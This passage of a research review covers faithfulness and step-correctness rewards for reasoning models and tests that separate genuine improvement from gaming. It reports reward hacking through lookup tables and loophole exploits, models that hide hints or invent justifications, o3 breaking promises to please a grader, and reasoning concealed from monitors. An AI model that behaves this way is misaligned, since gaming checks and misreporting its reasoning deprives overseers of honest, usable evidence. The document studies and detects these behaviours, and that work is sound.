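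Four of their measures alter the chain and track how the answer's probability changes. Early Answering cuts the chain short and Adding Mistake inserts an error, as Lanham and colleagues did, and Filler Token replaces the chain with dots. If the chain is faithful, these three changes should lower the probability, while Paraphrasing, which rewords the start of the chain, should leave it the same. A fifth measure, CC-SHAP, compares which words of the question influence the chain and which influence the answer. The last, an unlearning measure, removes the knowledge behind a step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes.

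| Trained on | Tested on | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four alterations | The other three, science questions | 45 of 72 |
| One of the four alterations | The other three, logic questions | 51 of 72 |
| One of the four alterations | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The other five, science questions | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | The other five, logic questions | 23 of 25 |

Random changes would improve about 36 of 72 cases, so 45 improvements are weak evidence of transfer. Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning measure as a target because its gains transferred most consistently. But the changes were small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1.

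The clearest conflict was between Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing. Training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to mistakes can also become sensitive to harmless rewording. Experiments with merged models fit this explanation. When they combined the parameter changes from Early Answering and Filler Token training in one Llama model, its Early Answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but its Paraphrasing score fell from −0.022 to −0.040, further from the ideal of zero.

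The same concern applies to CIR, which is closely related to Early Answering. A higher CIR could partly mean that the model's answers have become easier to disturb. To measure how much of the gain came from this, one could reword the chains of Yu and colleagues' trained models and check whether the answers stayed the same.

### A consistency reward that led to copying

A simpler way to reward faithfulness is to check only whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tried this at Apple on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. Under an outcome reward, the model became more accurate, but it also more often argued for one option and then chose another. The team then rewarded a right answer only if a separate language model judged that it matched the reasoning.

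By itself, the new reward kept reasoning and answers aligned and generally improved accuracy on ordinary questions. The team also combined it with training examples meant to make the model more robust. They added a caption or the opening of a chain of thought to 40% of the examples from the two main datasets, and the added text was wrong half the time. The model was supposed to learn to check this text against the picture, but training often collapsed, and the model copied whatever text it received.

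In one test, a picture showed carrot sticks, but the caption called them celery. The model trained on the captions with the consistency reward repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered celery. A model trained on the captions without the consistency reward described the picture first and answered carrot sticks. In another test, the model with the consistency reward answered "right" to a yes-or-no question.

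Zhao and colleagues think that correct captions made full reward too easy to earn, because copying a correct caption gives both a right answer and perfectly consistent reasoning. Copying earns nothing when the caption is wrong, so a model that could read pictures well would earn more by looking. The weaker model apparently never learned to read them well enough to benefit. The collapse may not be inevitable, because results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, and the team describes these combined runs as early attempts.

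Consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The lamp solution written after the fact and the copied caption both agree with their answers without being faithful.

### Rewards for agreeing with a document

Some papers that report rewarding "faithfulness" reward source fidelity, meaning agreement with a supplied document. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, call their method FaithRL, a name that a different method also uses. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that answered questions about news articles. The article supported 67% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning chains had no unsupported sentences. When only the steps most relevant to the answer were counted, 39% of chains had none.

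Nie and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the unsupported sentences, and the model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. The rate is high by design, because they kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time. Still, the result shows that false sentences that did not harm one answer can reflect misunderstandings that harm others.

The step reward gives +1 to each sentence that a small classifier judges to be supported and −1 to every other sentence, but only in solutions with correct answers. A second technique cuts a solution just before its first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there. The two versions are identical up to the cut, so the difference between their rewards applies to the text after it.

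A sentence copied from the document always counts as supported, whether or not it helps. The padded lamp solution would score very well under such a reward. Nie and colleagues added a penalty based on information gain to counter this gaming.

Across five sets of questions, the supplied text supported 79.8% of the model's answers after training with this method, compared with 77.3% after ordinary GRPO. On a word-overlap measure of accuracy, this method scored 62.3 and GRPO scored 38.7. That gap overstates the method's benefit, because the model scored 44.9 before training and GRPO lowered its score. The best competing method scored 54.2.

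Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call this property context faithfulness in *GRACE*. They had human annotators label each step in 437 reasoning chains. Of the chains with at least one unsupported or invalid step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The team chose chains on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure doesn't represent ordinary use. They also found that adding step labels of this kind to reinforcement learning improved accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning. Reliability here means the documents support the steps, not that the answers depend on them.

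### Changing the update instead of the reward

All the methods so far use a measure of faithfulness either as a reward or to choose examples for the model to imitate. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) kept the reward the same and changed which parts of each solution the model learns from. For a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$, they require a faithful chain to meet three conditions.

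- **Sufficiency.** The chain settles the answer, so little uncertainty remains once someone has read it. In symbols, the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness.** The chain includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer to someone who has read the chain: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain changes the answer.

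The after-the-fact lamp solution is sufficient but not necessary. A chain that silently follows a hint is incomplete.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the chain and record its uncertainty. For completeness and necessity, they calculate how strongly a small change in each token's internal representation would affect the model's answer. Writing $g_t$ for the size of that effect at token $t$, they take the shares that belong to the prompt and to the chain:

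$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

A faithful chain should give a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec. The experiments also included a more direct measure of necessity, KL-Nec, which is how much the model's predictions change when the answer's access to the chain is blocked.

The measures were checked on science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Four leading language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. By that standard, Qwen3-8B was faithful in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order. KL-Nec ranked them in the opposite order, by a statistically significant margin.

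One possible reason is that a model can often recover its answer from the prompt alone, particularly when the prompt contains a hint. Removing the chain then barely changes its predictions, even if the model used the chain when it had it. CIR relies on a similar comparison, so it may share this weakness. The successful measures also call for caution, because with only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time, and acknowledging a hint is a disputed standard of faithfulness.

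#### Learning only from the chain

In ordinary training, every position in the text contributes to the change in the model's parameters. The model can therefore learn to copy a hint when it writes the answer, without changing its reasoning. Jia and colleagues' method, CoT Gradient, uses the same solutions, scores and GRPO values but keeps only the contributions from positions in the chain. If the prompt would have changed a parameter by 0.5, the chain by 0.2 and the answer by 0.6, the parameter now changes by 0.2.

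For a layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and constant term $b$, they write this as

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + \big(X \odot (1-m)\big)\,\text{sg}(W) + b,$$

where $m$ is 1 at positions in the chain and 0 elsewhere, and $\text{sg}(W)$ is a copy of the weights that the update ignores. The output $Y$ is the same as in an ordinary layer. The answer still influences training, because the model refers back to the chain when it writes the answer, and that link carries the learning signal to the chain.

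The experiments compared CoT Gradient with three other changes to the update. The update mask stops the answer from referring directly to the prompt while the update is calculated. The gradient mask allows that reference but blocks learning through it. FACT disturbs the model's representation of the prompt, so relying directly on the prompt is less useful.

#### Hints, lookup tables and unfamiliar hints

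In the arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues added to each problem a professor's guess that was correct 75% of the time. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to follow the guess, even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. All four changes to the update made the model mention the guess more often. CoT Gradient also made the model clearly more accurate on problems with wrong guesses.

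The count of mentions is loose because it includes any chain that contains the guessed number. When the guess is correct, an honest calculation contains that number too. A better test was to change the number in either the prompt or the chain and compare the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain had at least about as much effect as changing the prompt.

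In the code-repair experiment, a model received a faulty program and the tests that would determine its reward. It could repair the program or write a lookup table that returned the expected output for each visible test. With every training method, models soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about 32% of the 4-billion-parameter model's programs passed the hidden tests. Cheating with lookup tables became more common throughout.

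After ordinary training, the model almost never revealed the lookup table in its reasoning. In one case it discussed empty lists and invalid input, then submitted a table of the visible tests. With CoT Gradient, the table usually appeared in the reasoning before the model submitted it. A separate language model judged that the reasoning revealed the shortcut in nearly all cases of cheating. The update mask and FACT also helped, but less consistently, and the gradient mask did not help. Results with a 12-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern.

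In the hardest test, Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. Models trained with CoT Gradient and ordinary GRPO were about equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. During GRPO training, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the reasoning chains that followed a hint, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed level.

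These results are harder to explain as gaming than a rise in a rewarded score would be, because the model was not rewarded for mentioning hints or lookup tables. The gradient measures are less independent evidence, since the method itself restricts gradients, but the behaviour in all three experiments supports the same conclusion. Disclosure improved, but the model relied less on the shortcut only in the arithmetic experiment. All the models were small by current standards, and the shortcuts were easy to recognize.

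### Teaching disclosure before reinforcement learning

A trainer can also change the model before reinforcement learning begins, leaving the reward and the update as they are. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took chains of thought in which a model had followed a cue without saying so, had a language model rewrite them to say that the cue had been followed, and trained the first model on the rewritten versions. During reinforcement learning, they then rewarded the model for giving wrong answers that new cues pointed to.

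After this training, 6% of the model's responses exploited a cue without disclosing it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. As with Yu and colleagues' expert examples, a habit that the model had before reinforcement learning persisted even though the reward didn't depend on it.

Hase and Potts compared this preparation with their own method, CST, on general-knowledge questions. CST raised their combined score by 27 points, and the earlier method raised it by 5. They did not follow either method with reinforcement learning that rewarded the use of cues, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of disclosure would better persist through such training.

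## What large developers report from their own training

Most of the controlled experiments above used models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models publish less about their training, and usually describe one long run instead of comparing two runs that differ in only one reward.

### Hints that Claude left out

In 2025 Anthropic tested how often two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, disclosed a hint that had influenced their answers. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a line of metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and giving it the answer. Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, the rates were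 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The team suspected that the models omitted hints partly because they hardly needed their written reasoning to answer. Training on harder problems might make a model rely more on its reasoning and so disclose more. To test this, they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome rewards on difficult mathematics and coding problems. Disclosure at first rose 63% from its starting rate on one test and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and 20% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. If those early gains cover most of the rise, the snapshot's disclosure rate started between 12% and 20%.

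The gains in Xiong and colleagues' much smaller models levelled off in a similar way, so this pattern may not depend much on scale.

Anthropic also trained the model in environments where hints pointed to wrong answers and choosing those answers earned the reward. One hint was a snippet of the grader's code. The model learned to take the hinted answer on over 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Often it invented a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model asked which of four things raises cancer risk sees a hint that the answer is fish, and writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint. This kind of training damages step correctness as well as disclosure, because the model has to argue for a false answer.

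One objection is that these hints are too easy to use. A model can read "the answer is C" and answer C without writing any reasoning, so the hint need not appear in its chain of thought. Anthropic makes this point about its own tasks and suggests that on harder ones a model may be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning. It also found lower disclosure on harder questions, which seems to count against this, but a hint to a GPQA question is as easy to copy as a hint to an MMLU question and saves the model more work. A proper test would need hints that take many steps to use, such as an answer in a cipher. Until then, the 28% and 20% are best read as figures for influences that a model can act on without writing anything.

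### DeepSeek's case against learned graders

DeepSeek avoided learned graders when it trained R1-Zero to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the risk of reward hacking, the computation needed to retrain the graders, and the complexity they add to training. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a large model can become far more accurate without a grader that scores each reasoning step.

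DeepSeek did later reward one property of the reasoning text. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, so R1's training added

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

DeepSeek rewarded chains of thought for the share of their words that were in the target language, so a 200-word English chain with 30 Chinese words in it earns 0.85. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred readable reasoning. The reward is unusually close to the property it is meant to measure, so the model has little room to game it. But a readable chain can still earn the full reward if it is wrong or plays no part in producing the answer.

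DeepSeek used learned graders for tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the result. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning because it found that longer training on their scores could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to reduce interference with the reasoning, while the safety grader scored the reasoning too. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that strong penalties on the content of a model's reasoning can lead it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

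### A grader with its own grader

Rules can't check a proof written in ordinary language, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. DeepSeek therefore returned to learned graders later in 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.

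Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the grader was trained with the reward $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematician's. This reward depends only on the score, so the grader can be rewarded for faulty reasoning, as in the lucky lamp example. Suppose a mathematician gives a proof 0 because its induction step is invalid. A grader that gives it 0 for an imaginary error in the first line still receives the full reward.

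The remedy was a second grader, which reads the first one's analysis and judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Experts marked examples to train it. Its verdict then multiplied the first grader's reward, so a correct score with invented faults no longer earned anything. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second grader supplied those quality figures, however, and its approval was part of what training rewarded. (The paper calls this an improvement in the grader's "faithfulness", meaning that the faults it lists are real.)

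Shao and colleagues then used the first grader to train a model that writes proofs. The model also had to assess its own proof in the same format. Its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score and $m$ is a mark for the quality of the self-assessment. A badly formatted response earns nothing.

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's assessment | Reward |
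|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, well justified | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real faults | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0, with the real faults | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and a still higher one for fixing it. Before this training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader easily found errors in them. But the formula compares the model's assessment only with the grader's score, so a flawed proof receives a reward of 1.00 if the grader and the model both rate it as perfect.

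Everything therefore depends on the grader keeping up with the model. After each round of training, the team labelled new proofs and retrained the grader on them, eventually by an automatic procedure:

1. The grader writes many separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports faults, several second-grader judgments decide by majority whether the faults are real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, that becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are thrown away.

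In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

It works because the analysis is repeated. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a subtle gap, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses will catch it. But analyses by the same model aren't independent, and all 64 will miss any kind of error that the grader never detects.

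This partly answers the objection in *DeepSeek-R1*. In the small-model experiments where policies gamed a grader, the grader usually stayed fixed while the policy changed. Here the grader keeps learning from the policy's latest proofs, so a trick that works in one round can be labelled a failure in the next. The procedure also removes much of the human work of retraining, but it requires a great deal of computation.

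Mathematicians marked the final proofs, and their marks are the best evidence that the scores tracked real quality. They judged that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds. Proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work. These results come from the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the second grader. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but this is weaker evidence because the system's own grader did the marking.

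### Proofs that a computer checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Confident wording can't make an invalid step pass. This is the limiting case for checking step correctness, because the check is exact.

Lean's check is exact only for the formal statement. The lucky lamp solution, which adds 2 vans to 2 crates, becomes (2 + 2) × 12 = 48 in symbols, and Lean will accept it because the equation is true. The mistake is in the translation, which assumes that vans plus crates gives the number of crates. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the question.

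The check also does not measure whether a step is useful. A proof can contain any number of true lemmas that it never uses, so adding up a reward for each accepted step would again reward filler. Rewarding only the completed proof avoids this, but loses the early feedback that step rewards are supposed to provide.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the model's reasoning was faithful. One model might work out a proof in its chain of thought, while another recalls the same proof from its training data after writing some unrelated remarks. Lean accepts both because the files are identical. The difference hardly matters to a mathematician, since the theorem is proved either way, but it matters a good deal to someone reading the chain of thought to learn why a model acted as it did. Most such actions also have no formal statement to check.

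### Reward-seeking in o3

A small model can learn to game a grader even if it has no concept of a grader, because training reinforces whatever scored well. A more capable model might work out what the grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers created conditions in which the two would act differently.

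Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced the same task, in which finishing the work meant breaking an explicit promise. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader and the leadership must be affecting what they do. The researchers used training documents instead of prompts because a capable model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognize it as a test and act accordingly.

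They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities and left out safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A broader test used harmless coding habits, such as a preference for double quotes, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions again followed the grader's preference more on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

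In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the models seem to have taken such actions without writing any explicit reasoning about graders.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been taught to game its rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Learning to exploit particular rewards may therefore make a model more attentive to graders in general.

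The o3 result bears on how far anyone can trust a step grader's scores. A reward-seeking model that can predict the grader's criteria will write steps to suit them, and might write differently if its context suggested that someone else was reading. However, the o3 run didn't test step rewards, and comparing stages of one run can't show which part of the training caused the change.

Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because a model that works out what its grader rewards can earn high scores on many kinds of task.

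A simplified example shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. If a run of 1,000 updates uses one kind of task, a skill specific to that task gets all 1,000, but if it uses 100 kinds, each specific skill gets about 10. A habit of working out what the grader will check can benefit from every update, provided it carries over between tasks. The same is true of good habits, such as checking one's arithmetic, so variety doesn't in itself favour reward-seeking over sound reasoning. It does complicate the usual advice to vary the questions. Adding a question with three vans exposes the model that adds vans to crates, but a wide enough range of questions may also reward a model for learning how questions get marked.

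Arguments about which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures so that researchers can compare and test such arguments.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI hasn't released the intermediate versions of o3, so outsiders have to repeat the experiment on other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This shows that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it is weak evidence about whether the o3 result is right, because the two models differ in far more than their rewards.

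In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) ran into a similar difficulty with another OpenAI result. OpenAI had found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on many other tests. Its training environments and data are unknown, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own. They reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, but the effects were much weaker on two other open models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Without the original data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those explanations are right or the effect is less general than it looked.

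DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can cut the model's reasoning short to see how much its answers depend on that reasoning. Finding out whether a particular reward produced the dependence would take a second training run at the same scale without that reward, and only a few organizations could afford one.

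## Tests that separate real improvement from gaming

If two training runs are identical except for one added reward, the run with that reward will almost certainly score higher on it, whether or not the model's reasoning improved. Useful tests are ones where real improvement and gaming would produce different results.

### Accuracy, audits and second measures

The easiest test is to plot the rewarded score against accuracy on new questions, using versions of the model saved throughout training. If a step reward is improving the reasoning, both should rise. If the model is gaming the reward, the score keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off or started to fall. Stopping early can hide this, as it would have in Gao and colleagues' run with normalized step scores. The test also fails on questions that are far too hard, because accuracy on them stays near zero under any reward. Flat accuracy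 isn't evidence against a faithfulness reward, which is meant to change how the model reaches its answers, not how many it gets right.

An expert audit can show whether the steps are correct. Experts read right-answer solutions from both models, mixed together and unlabelled, and mark any false or unsupported step. They should find fewer such steps than before if the reasoning has improved, and as many or more if the model is gaming the reward. Small audits can easily miss a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point gap that Mang and colleagues' annotators found, a team would need about 1,400 solutions from each model, more than three times as many as those annotators had. The auditors should also compare the models on questions that both solve, since a model that solves harder questions has more chances to make a mistake. An audit of the text cannot distinguish the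 lamp solution that was worked out from the one written after the fact.

Rephrasing a solution without changing its mathematics shows how much of its score comes from wording. The score should barely change if it depends on the reasoning, and drop if it depends on the style. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, 43% of the gain disappeared after rephrasing. The untrained model's solutions need the same rephrasing as a control. A small drop rules out only tricks of wording, because rephrasing doesn't remove padding.

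Real improvement should also show up on a measure not used in training, such as Yu and colleagues' stricter sufficiency score. When they replaced the outside reader, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1-mini, the changes in sufficiency had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. The score is therefore stable, but both readers come from OpenAI and may misread the same chains. A second measure can also fall without gaming. FaithMATE's second measure fell when training for sensitivity to mistakes also made answers more sensitive to harmless rewording.

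### Whether the answer needs the reasoning

A team can test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the chain short, as Lanham and colleagues did. If the model has come to rely more on its reasoning, early cuts should change the answer more often than they did before training. If it has only learned to write longer or more impressive chains, early cuts should change the answer no more often, or less often. The questions must be hard enough that the model can't answer them immediately. The measure can also rise for bad reasons, such as when the model invents a number late in the chain. In Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, causal importance correlated at 0.7 with chain length, so a study of a length reward should compare chains of similar length.

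Training a control model to answer without reasoning tests whether the task needs a chain at all. If the control is just as accurate, reasoning added nothing to accuracy, as on many of the puzzles where causal importance had collapsed. If the control is much worse, the chain probably helps the original model reach its answers. But the control is a separate model and may have learned a different method, so its success doesn't prove that the original model ignores its own chain.

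Misleading hints can test whether a model's reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. The team adds hints of a kind that never appeared in training and, among the answers that change to match the hint, counts how often the reasoning acknowledges its influence. A general improvement should carry over to the new hints, as it did for Jia and colleagues' model, which had trained without any hints. A model that has only learned to recognize the training hints should do no better than before. However, training can also change which answers are counted. If it makes the model resist most hints, the few it still follows may be the subtlest, and disclosure could fall even though the model has become more honest. The team should therefore report how often the model follows hints as well as how often it discloses them.

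### TRACE

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, detect gaming by cutting a model's reasoning short, a method they call TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one can get its reward after very little reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long chain.

1. Take a solution and cut its chain at several points, measured as percentages of its length.
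2. At each cut, close the reasoning and make the model answer. For mathematics, do this five times.
3. Score these answers with the same reward that training used, loopholes included, and average them.
4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of the chain that the model had written. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
5. Compare it with the average score of the model before training. A higher score counts as gaming.

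Suppose a team cuts a lamp solution at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A model that works the problem out might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, for an area of about 0.33. A model that finds the answer in the prompt might earn 0.8 and then 1 at every later cut, for an area of about 0.98. TRACE is nearly the reverse of causal importance, which is high when the answer becomes likely only late in the chain.

To test the detector, Wang and colleagues trained models in environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the correct answer appeared at the start of each mathematics question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. One model calculated 115,200 for a problem about arranging books, then submitted −115,200. The coding environments either included a solution that the model was told not to use or accepted any program containing the word "else". To identify solutions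 that exploited a loophole, the team replaced the hint with a wrong one or ran the answer through a proper checker, and counted those that then failed.

TRACE was compared with a monitor, a larger Qwen model (72 billion parameters for mathematics, 32 billion for code) that read the reasoning and judged whether it was genuine. When a 3-billion-parameter model had trained with answers in its prompts, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only some of the mathematics data contained a loophole, TRACE rose above 0.8 and scored higher than the monitor.

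The monitor did badly because the text contained so little evidence of gaming. A model that copies a program can describe a sensible algorithm first, and adding a minus sign at the end doesn't change the reasoning before it. TRACE detected the minus signs because the model was already giving negative answers when interrupted early.

TRACE had an advantage here because these loopholes were very easy to use. When Wang and colleagues disguised the hint as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, the models took longer to learn to exploit it, and they wrote the calculation out, so the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch them. This supports Anthropic's suggestion that models can't easily hide an influence that takes work to use. It also means that TRACE is most useful for quick shortcuts and a monitor for ones that take more work.

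A model can get a high TRACE score without cheating if it already knows the answer, guesses well on multiple-choice questions, or keeps writing long after it has finished. If the starting model already cheats, the threshold is too high and TRACE will miss some cheating. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on questions known to contain no loophole. TRACE also needs a chain of thought to cut short, and one small coding model stopped writing any.

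They also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. They sorted solutions into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The language model found the disguised answers, but it failed to find them when the monitor had sorted the solutions. This is weak evidence that TRACE can uncover a loophole nobody suspects, because the instructions had already told the language model that cheating cases typically have hints at the start of the question.

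### Placebo rewards

A model's accuracy can really improve during training without the content of the reward causing the improvement. To check, a team can repeat the training with a placebo reward that carries no information about the reasoning, keeping everything else the same. If the reward's content matters, accuracy should rise much less in the placebo run.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the outcome reward by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

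| A solution earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is right | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. The Llama and OLMo models tested gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

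In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues trace the improvement from random rewards to GRPO's limits on the size of each update. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has fallen more than 20% below its value when the model wrote the solution, further penalties have no effect but rewards still do, so random rewards push the probability back up on average. Once it has risen more than 20%, the reverse happens, and random rewards push it down. But a token that started at 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 1.02. It gets only the upward push, so the model does more of what it was already likely to do.

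One such habit of this model was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although nothing ran the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% of the time without it. The share of solutions with code rose from 65% to over 90% under the uninformative rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was mostly recalling answers. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and it answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for a Llama model were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, after the Qwen model's training, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The team then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable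 gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

The evidence that the model had seen MATH-500 is strong. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about why random rewards helped, because writing code without running it may also be less useful for long sums with decimals. The two explanations are compatible, since the model was also already likely to recall memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards* reports that on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to a level it could already reach with a different prompt format. Later papers still disagree about the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers in particular layers of the network,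 whereas *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasizes how random rewards change the randomness of the model's output.

Many step-reward experiments used Qwen2.5 models, so their before-and-after gains are weak evidence that the step reward helped. Comparisons with an outcome-only run are stronger evidence, because both runs include any gains that training produces by itself. The best placebo for a step reward would keep the grader's scores but shuffle them among the solutions to each question. The added rewards would then have the same range and average as before, but no connection to the steps.

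### Several seeds

Two runs with the same reward can differ because the random seed affects the order of the questions and the solutions that the model samples. Training with each reward on several seeds shows whether the difference between rewards is larger than the difference between seeds. With one attempt at each of 30 AIME questions, a model that is right half the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, not counting the variation between training seeds. More attempts per question reduce that error but don't measure the variation between training runs.

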